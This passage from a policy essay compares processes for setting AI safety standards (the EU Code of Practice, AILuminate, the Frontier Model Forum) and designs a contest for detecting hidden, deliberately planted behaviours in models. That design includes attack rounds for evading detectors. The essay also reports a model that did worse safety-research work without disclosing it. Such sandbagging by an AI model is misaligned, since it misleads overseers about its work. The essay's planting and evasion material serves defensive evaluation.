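The Commission and the member states approved the Code, and 26 companies were among the first to sign, according to Euronews. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign any of it. The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) quotes xAI as calling the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach".

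The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, down from 28 on an earlier Commission list. The organisations no longer listed are small, and every big developer on the earlier list remains. Neither list includes DeepSeek or Z.ai, two of the best-known Chinese developers.

Signing the Code has legal advantages, so the number of signatures is weak evidence that the companies think it is good. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that show compliance in other ways. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, adds that signatories can expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and also reports that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.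 Meta's refusal, however, shows that a large company could decline.

### Industry consortia

#### AILuminate

MLCommons, already known for benchmarks that measure the speed of AI hardware, released AILuminate in December 2024. AILuminate tests how often a chatbot gives unsafe answers in 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, child sexual exploitation, weapons of mass destruction, suicide and self-harm, hate, privacy and defamation. Another category covers specialised advice, such as medical or legal advice that a chatbot should not give without a warning.

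The first version had 24,000 prompts. MLCommons set aside half for practice and kept the other half hidden for official tests. A group of AI models then judged whether each answer broke the rules for its category.

A chatbot gets one of five grades, most of which depend on how it compares with a reference made from small, openly available models. That reference might, for example, give unsafe answers to 2% of prompts.

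| Grade | Rule | Unsafe answers in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Less than 0.1% unsafe answers | Less than 0.1% |
| Very good | Less than half the reference rate | 0.1% to 1% |
| Good | Half to one and a half times the reference rate | 1% to 3% |
| Fair | One and a half to three times the reference rate | 3% to 6% |
| Poor | More than three times the reference rate | More than 6% |

No chatbot earned the top grade when MLCommons launched its benchmark. MLCommons deserves credit for setting a threshold that its own members' products didn't meet, since many AI standards let companies choose their own. The middle grades are less demanding, and "Good" means about as safe as some small models from 2024, which may not be safe enough for a child or somebody in a crisis.

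The test also has trouble measuring rates as low as 0.1%. If the hidden prompts are spread evenly, each category has 1,000. A chatbot that answers all of them safely could still have a true failure rate of about 0.3% in that category. And if the judges wrongly flag one safe answer in 500, a perfectly safe chatbot will score 0.2% and miss the top grade.

Each prompt in the first version was a single request. In 2025 MLCommons released a trial version of a separate test of how well chatbots resist attempts to get round their safeguards, and most chatbots did worse on it.

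MLCommons gets much of its money from member companies, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, whose models it graded when the benchmark launched. The group that designed the benchmark included employees of AI companies as well as academics. Those employees brought practical knowledge and helped get the benchmark out in about a year, but their involvement also meant that the companies being graded helped decide which hazards count and what makes an answer unsafe. Hiding the test prompts keeps a company from learning the questions, but the company can still argue for easier rules. The published results show some independence, because models from Meta and OpenAI got lower grades than Anthropic's.

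#### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The forum publishes technical reports on subjects such as testing models for dangerous abilities. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models.

The Forum's main advantage is access to information that isn't public. A company that discovers a new way around its safeguards can warn its rivals in confidence, whereas attackers could also read a warning posted to an open mailing list. The Forum's staff can also ask people who run tests on the newest models what works, months before an academic could find out.

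But the Forum's members pay for it, run it and are the companies its advice applies to. No consumer group or government can block a report. Outsiders don't see the earlier drafts, so they can't trace how a provision changed, as they can with the EU Code. Competition between the members does little to prevent a recommendation that is too easy for all of them to meet.

Governments may come to rely more on such groups. In September 2026 President Trump asked leading AI companies to undertake "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. ABC News reported that, as of early November, the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies.

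### How the three routes compare

Only AILuminate can be tested in anything like the way cryptographers test a cipher. A critic can look for a chatbot that earns a high grade but gives dangerous answers, or check the automated judges against human experts. The Code is harder to check because much of it concerns procedures. One commitment requires developers to assign responsibility for managing risk, give the people responsible appropriate resources and promote a "healthy risk culture". In October 2026 the European Commission published a legal study of this commitment, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which discusses how to interpret it and offers a detailed checklist. The advice is useful, but companies had signed the Code more than a year earlier, and two of them could have read the same sentence differently in the meantime.

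NIST's zero drafts are too new to judge. NIST has also published a report on how to tell whether an AI standard meets its goals, but the report offers only a "sketch" of a possible approach.

Capture can come from government or from industry. At CAISI the clearest pressure comes from the White House, which can replace the director and stop publication without editing any guidance. Large developers had the best access to the chairs of the EU Code, and they fund the consortia. Outsiders have the best evidence about the EU process because they could compare four public drafts with leaked lobbying papers. That evidence makes the Code look worse than the Forum's reports, but nobody can make the same comparison for the Forum.

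The Code has the widest formal adoption among leading Western developers, partly because of its legal advantages. Companies choose whether to seek an AILuminate grade, so those that do may be the ones that expect to do well. NIST's guidance is also voluntary, but government purchasing could change that. CAISI has agreed to support the evaluation of AI systems during procurement by the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government. If officials start requiring suppliers to follow CAISI's methods, companies that want federal contracts will have to use them, whatever SC 42 decides about the zero drafts.

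## Matching the process to the kind of AI safety standard

The best process for setting a standard depends on how disagreements about a draft can be settled. A cipher's designer and its attacker can run the attack to see whether it works. Two programmers who read a sentence differently can test whether their programs work together. A committee has no experiment to determine how often a company should review its risks, so its members bargain and vote. Decisions about how much danger the public should accept should be made by people the public can remove from office.

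This suggests using competitions for test methods that organisers can score against known answers, and rough consensus for reporting formats and the protocols AI agents use. Formal committees would write management-system standards, and public authorities would set pass marks. Each pairing faces a serious objection.

### Competitions for test methods

A contest needs entries that do the same job and agreement on what counts as breaking one. Most AI tests don't meet the second condition, but some can. Organisers can compare an automated judge's labels for chatbot answers with labels from a panel of experts. They can also test a fault-detection method on models in which they have planted faults. Since the organisers have an answer key in both cases, a method's score doesn't depend on its designer's reputation.

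However, organisers can score only the questions they already know the answers to, and regulators care about the questions that can't yet be scored. Kalkar and colleagues make the related point that outside evaluators can show they apply a method properly without showing that the method supports the claims people make with it. They cite the US nuclear regulator, whose guidance covers comparing computer predictions of reactor accidents with experimental data. Although the experiments aren't real meltdowns, a program that fails to predict their results is unlikely to predict a meltdown correctly.

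A contest can do the same for AI by eliminating methods that miss known faults, though it can't prove that a method works on unknown ones. Even that would help a regulator choose among commercial testing services.

### Rough consensus for formats and agent protocols

An agent protocol is a set of rules for how AI agents, programs that act on somebody's behalf, exchange requests with websites and with each other. Companies can find ambiguities in a protocol before customers do if they each write their own code from the published text and test it together. For example, a protocol might let a shopping agent tell a shop how much the agent's owner has allowed it to spend, and one company might apply that limit to each purchase while another applies it to the whole day. A reporting format can be tested the same way, by having one company write a report about a flaw in a model and another check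 whether its software can read it.

Mueller and Yoo draw on the history of the internet to support this approach. In the 1980s, ISO planned a complete set of network standards, called Open Systems Interconnection, with the backing of many governments. The set was far too complex to be practical. The IETF relied on running code, and its protocols were widely adopted instead.

AI companies may have less reason to cooperate on safety standards than internet companies had to cooperate on protocols, which their products couldn't work without. Roberts and Ziosi reach this conclusion in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, for which they interviewed 50 people who write AI standards, use them or work on competing documents, with bias in language models as their case study. Interviewees said that several leading AI companies, including OpenAI, were largely absent from formal standards work.

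This objection is much weaker for agent protocols than for reporting formats. A shopping agent that can't exchange data with shops is useless, so its maker has a commercial reason to agree on a protocol. But a company loses little by publishing a flaw report that nobody else's software can read, and may even prefer to do so. Engineers could still write a good reporting format by rough consensus, but a regulator or a large buyer would probably have to require companies to use it.

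Working implementations can't show that an agent protocol is secure, so the group would also need the kind of formal analysis that researchers did for TLS 1.3.

### Formal committees for management systems

Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees noted that a certificate for a language model might lose its value soon after an auditor issued it, because the developer keeps changing the model. Certifying the organisation may make more sense, because a company's procedures change more slowly than its models. Formal standards bodies also have established certification processes and a reputation with governments, both of which a new consortium would have to build.

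Writing as chair of the European committee JTC 21, Hallensleben (2025) says in *Generative AI and international standardization* that standards draw legitimacy from consensus and from including everyone with a stake, although there are limits in practice. The Oxford interviews suggest these limits are severe. One interviewee said that large technology companies pay people to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil-society experts struggle to find five. Another thought a newcomer would need more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Some said that large companies influence several countries' votes by placing experts on their national committees.

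A management-system standard sets no limit on what the product does, so a committee should tie the standard's procedures to something outside the company's control. For example, the standard could require a developer to run the current version of a named test, publish the result and compare it with a legal limit. Roberts and Ziosi similarly recommend that formal bodies write the general rules and faster groups, such as MLCommons or government institutes, supply detailed tests.

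That arrangement gives a lot of power to whoever updates the test, since they could make the test easier without any country voting on the change. The committee should therefore set conditions for the test, such as a published error rate and an owner independent of the companies being graded. It should stop referring to any test that no longer meets those conditions.

### Public authorities for pass marks

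The four-fifths rule is a US rule of thumb that hiring may be discriminatory if a protected group's selection rate is less than 80% of the most favoured group's. If an employer interviews half the men who apply, for example, it should interview at least 40% of the women. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said it would be illegal to use a standard based on this rule in the UK. An international committee could still define how to calculate the ratio and its margin of error, and let each country decide what ratio is acceptable.

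Kalkar and colleagues divide the work similarly. Lawmakers decide which risks and uses need independent evaluation, standards bodies describe how to evaluate them, and evaluators supply "evidence, not verdicts". Regulators, courts and buyers then decide what to do about the findings.

Mueller and Yoo argue that laws go out of date too quickly. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took at least 10^25 computing operations. A Californian bill, SB 1047, would have put extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which reportedly matched advanced Western models with considerably less computing power. Several commentators said the bill's threshold would have been obsolete before it took effect.

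The example is a stronger argument against compute thresholds than against pass marks in general. Training compute is an input, and its relation to danger changes whenever somebody finds a more efficient method. A limit on the harm itself should last longer. For instance, an authority might require that no more than one in 1,000 attempts by a skilled tester produce working instructions for a weapon. Public tolerance for that risk probably changes more slowly than training methods, and experts can update the test without changing the limit.

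Politicians can also choose a lenient limit to please an industry, but they have to do so in a document that people can read. A draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would let the government act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as a cyberattack that could kill 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Kalkar and colleagues object that limits like these put developers' concerns ahead of more common harms. Voters can judge those numbers much more easily than a phrase such as "appropriate measures" in a committee's confidential draft.

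### A contest for finding hidden behaviours

A model has a hidden behaviour if it acts normally in most tests but, under conditions its users don't know about, does something they wouldn't want. For example, it might write secure code for everyone except the customers of one bank. An auditor could ask it thousands of ordinary questions and notice nothing wrong. Organisers can create such a model by further training an ordinary model on examples of the behaviour. They then know what the hidden behaviour is without anyone having to agree on a theory of deception first.

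The design below follows the stages of the AES contest, with changes for models that developers keep replacing.

#### The call for entries

The organiser publishes draft rules, takes comments and finalises the rules before anyone enters. The rules define what counts as a hidden behaviour, limit how much computing time a method may use on each model, and set how the score weighs a missed behaviour against a false alarm. Without that last rule, a method could find every planted behaviour by flagging every model.

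The contest has one division for methods that may inspect a model's internal workings and another for methods that can only send it messages. The second exists because developers don't always give outside evaluators more access than that. A single ranking would be of little use to a regulator who can't see inside the model.

Each team submits its software and a written explanation. The method must give a verdict on every model and describe what triggers any behaviour it reports. The organiser's staff can then test whether the described trigger produces that behaviour.

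#### The test models

The organiser prepares some models with planted behaviours and some without, and keeps them all on its own machines. Teams get a practice set with the answers, but the organiser runs their software on the real test models. It also publishes a hash of the answer list beforehand.

Clean models need as much extra training as the planted ones, but on harmless material. Otherwise a method could score well just by detecting recent training. Several unconnected groups should do the planting, each with its own technique, so that a method can't succeed by recognising one group's habits.

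#### Attack rounds

After the first round of scoring, the organiser publishes the surviving methods in full and pays outsiders to defeat them. An attacker supplies a recipe for planting a behaviour, and the organiser uses it on ten new models. The attack succeeds if independent testers, who know the trigger, confirm that the behaviour is there and the method misses it in at least five of the models. Attackers can also win by producing clean models that cause false alarms. A team may repair its method between rounds, but the repaired version must repeat every test.

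#### The choice and the re-runs

The organiser publishes every score and every successful attack, and explains why it chose the winning method over the runners-up. It can recommend two methods if they tend to miss different models. Any later change to a winning method requires another attack round.

Every year the organiser repeats the scoring with new planted models and moves the old ones into the practice set. If somebody publishes a successful attack in the meantime, the organiser runs the tests early. This schedule is still slow compared with the industry, since Kalkar and colleagues estimate that a leading company releases a model every two months or so on average.

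They also describe a practice from forensic science that would suit this contest. Some laboratories test their staff with simulated cases, which organisers can mix into routine work so that the staff don't know which cases are tests. A contest organiser could slip a planted model into an ordinary audit to see whether people apply the winning method as carefully when there is no prize.

#### What a score would mean

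The figures below are an illustration, not the result of a real contest. Suppose a method examines 20 planted models and 20 clean ones.

| Measure | Result | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted models found | 16 of 20 | 80% | 56% to 94% |
| Clean models cleared | 17 of 20, with three false alarms | 85% | 62% to 97% |

The intervals show that the organiser can't estimate a method's detection rate precisely from only 20 models. A method with a true detection rate of 56% would still find 16 or more of them in about one contest in 40, and a method with a true rate of 94% would find 16 or fewer about as often.

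These intervals are too wide to rank methods with similar scores. Suppose another method finds 13 of the same planted models, or 65%, which gives an interval of 41% to 85%. Since both methods examined the same models, the organiser can also compare them case by case. Suppose the leader found everything its rival did and three more. If the methods were equally good, all three of those cases would favour the same method a quarter of the time. If the rival found nothing the leader missed, the leader would need to find six models that the rival missed before chance became an unlikely explanation by the usual 5% standard.

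A larger set of planted models narrows the interval, to about 74% to 85% if a method finds 160 of 200. The organiser should also rank the finalists on models that no method has been tested on before, because the top score in a crowded contest will partly reflect luck. If 15 methods each have a true detection rate of 80% and their results are independent, there is about a two-in-three chance that at least one of them finds 19 or more of 20 planted models.

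Even an accurate score can mislead a regulator. If the method were used on 1,000 real models, ten of which had a hidden behaviour, the method would find about eight of the ten and raise about 149 false alarms among the other 990. Only about one alarm in 20 would be genuine, so a regulator couldn't act on the verdict alone. The description of the trigger matters more, because a second team can test it.

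#### From planted behaviours to natural ones

Success in the contest may not carry over to behaviours that nobody planted. Organisers can plant only behaviours they can imagine, and they would probably add them in a short period of extra training, which could leave traces that a detector learns to recognise. A behaviour that emerges over months of ordinary training might be more closely mixed up with the model's useful abilities.

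They could check for this with a second set of models whose faults developers discovered by other means. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would be a candidate, since it did worse work on safety research without disclosing it, and OpenAI did not report planting that behaviour. There may be too few such models for a reliable score, and teams would already have read about the famous ones. But if a method finds 80% of planted behaviours and none of the natural ones, the organiser should report this prominently and not recommend the method for audits.

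### Six safeguards

Past failures suggest some rules that any of these processes could adopt.

| Safeguard | Failure it would have addressed | What the rule would have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Participants declare their employers, clients and funding | FrontierMath, 2024 | Mathematicians and readers would have known from the start that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark |
| Editors give a reason for every constant and threshold | Dual EC, 2006 | NIST would have had to explain where the NSA's points came from, or generate new ones |
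| Nobody makes a late change without a fresh review | The edit to Dual EC, 2007 | Reviewers could have asked why the new step was necessary before it made the back door easier to use |
| The standards body pays independent attackers | HAWK, 2026 | Somebody might have found the weakness before the third round, without waiting for a company to take an interest |
| A named owner can withdraw the standard quickly | Dual EC, 2007 to 2014 | The owner could have suspended it soon after the public warning, and not nearly seven years later |
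| Every standard has an expiry date | TEA1, from the mid-1990s | ETSI would regularly have had to decide whether a cipher with 32 bits of real strength deserved renewal |

These rules can be evaded or do harm if people apply them carelessly. For example, the BADA55 curves came with plausible reasons for their constants, so editors need to publish how they will choose a constant before they choose it.

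Kalkar and colleagues want to pay evaluators for completing agreed stages of work, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more failures. This makes sense for people whose judgement others have to trust. Nobody has to trust an attacker's judgement, because anyone with access to the models can run the attack and see whether it works. A standards body can therefore offer attackers a bounty and pay the people who judge the attacks a fixed fee.

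The power to withdraw a standard could also be abused, for example if a government pressed the owner to drop a test that embarrassed a favoured company. The owner should have to publish its reasons at once and first suspend the standard, so that others have a short period to object before the withdrawal becomes final.

A standard's expiry date should depend on how fast its subject changes. A set of test questions might last a year, and a management-system standard might last five. At renewal, the committee needs evidence that the standard has worked, but many standards bodies don't collect any. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has recommended that NIST support testbeds for monitoring whether AI standards are effective. Results from these testbeds would make it harder for a committee to renew a standard out of habit.

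### Who should lead

*Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) urged AI researchers to use existing international bodies, which had experience spreading standards around the world and whose standards other institutions could enforce. But Google and Microsoft were the only leading AI organisations on the US committee that feeds into SC 42, and none sat on the British one. Cihon suggested that researchers develop some standards independently and transfer them to an international body later. NIST's zero drafts now follow a similar route.

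*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) proposes a larger role for government institutes and assigns different standards to different groups of countries. Like-minded democracies would agree on safety thresholds for advanced models, since countries with similar values can do so more easily. The United States and China would work on matters such as responding to incidents, and the full membership of SC 42 would handle terminology and standards for connecting systems. The plan depends on the institutes keeping their expertise and independence, which looked easier in 2024 than it does after the recent turmoil at the American institute.

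Mueller and Yoo want open private bodies to lead, and suggest that governments could be limited to an advisory role like the one they have at ICANN, which manages internet domain names. To protect weaker participants, they suggest requiring consensus within each group of stakeholders. Under the usual definition of consensus, a body could in theory declare it even if civil-society groups made up 15% of participants and most of them objected, provided it had seriously considered their views. If each group had to agree, those objectors could block the draft.

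However, companies whose products might fail a limit on dangerous answers could also block a draft that included one, and the people the standard was supposed to protect could block a draft with a lenient limit. The likely result is a standard with no limit at all. Mueller and Yoo's rule works well for deciding how to measure a risk, but somebody else has to decide how much risk to allow.

Insurers could also help set standards. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, note that insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to manage the new hazards of electricity. An insurer loses money if a lax standard leads to accidents, so its interests differ usefully from a developer's. Several of the paper's contributors work for insurers, and its lead author works for a company that underwrites AI risks.

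The incentive also weakens for the worst disasters, because an insurer has much less reason to insist on a standard that prevents a disaster it won't pay for. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one fault could produce claims across many deployments at once. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses of this kind that they can't currently insure.

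#### Who chooses and pays the testers

A good standard can still fail if companies forum-shop for lenient testers. Kalkar and colleagues compare the present market for testing with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse, funded by voluntary industry fees, that would accredit auditors and assign them to companies. It argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, so it recommends that the government oversee private auditors rather than do the testing itself. But the clearinghouse would also answer to the government, and political pressure could affect which auditors it accredits.

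Kalkar and colleagues go further on funding and want a law that makes companies pay into a common fund, with a separately governed administrator to choose and pay the evaluators. This addresses the credit-rating problem better than an optional scheme, which a company worried about its results could stay out of. Such a law is also harder to enact. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets evaluators apply for official status but doesn't require any developer to use them. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028.

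### How soon to standardise

Cihon wanted researchers to get involved early, before governments had too much at stake. The cautionary example was mobile networks, where technical committees had become a place for the United States and China to compete over several generations of standards. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), a report funded by Google.org, also favours an early start on definitions and measurement, based on the experience of other industries, including nanotechnology and telecommunications.

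Mueller and Yoo are more cautious because a committee that writes a standard before anyone has built and tested the technology has to guess what will work, and companies that adopt the result may get only the illusion of safety. Roberts and Ziosi would keep new technical problems away from formal committees until the answers are better established. They also warn that fast-track procedures make capture easier because fewer people scrutinise the text.

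The pace of AI progress strengthens both arguments. According to Trout and colleagues, the length of the tasks that agents can complete on their own doubles about every four months. An ISO standard can take 36 months. If the trend held, agents could complete tasks about 500 times as long by the time a committee published the standard. A test designed at the start might no longer measure anything important, but people would also have used agents for three years without a standard.

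Much of this disagreement disappears once we recognize that the proposals concern different kinds of standards. Engineers can agree on terms and reporting formats now, because a poor format is easy to replace and researchers can't compare incidents without a shared format. Standards for test methods can also be introduced early if they expire soon afterward. Kalkar and colleagues would phase in legal requirements as researchers validate the methods, and would have evaluators disclose when no reliable method exists.

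Pass marks are the hardest kind of standard to time. An authority that sets a limit before a reliable test exists may choose the wrong one, but waiting for the test leaves no limit in the meantime. The authority could set a provisional limit, explain the number and let it lapse after a year unless someone justifies renewing it. Companies would complain about the uncertainty, with some justification, but they already change their models several times a year, and a limit based on last year's evidence shouldn't outlast the models it covers.
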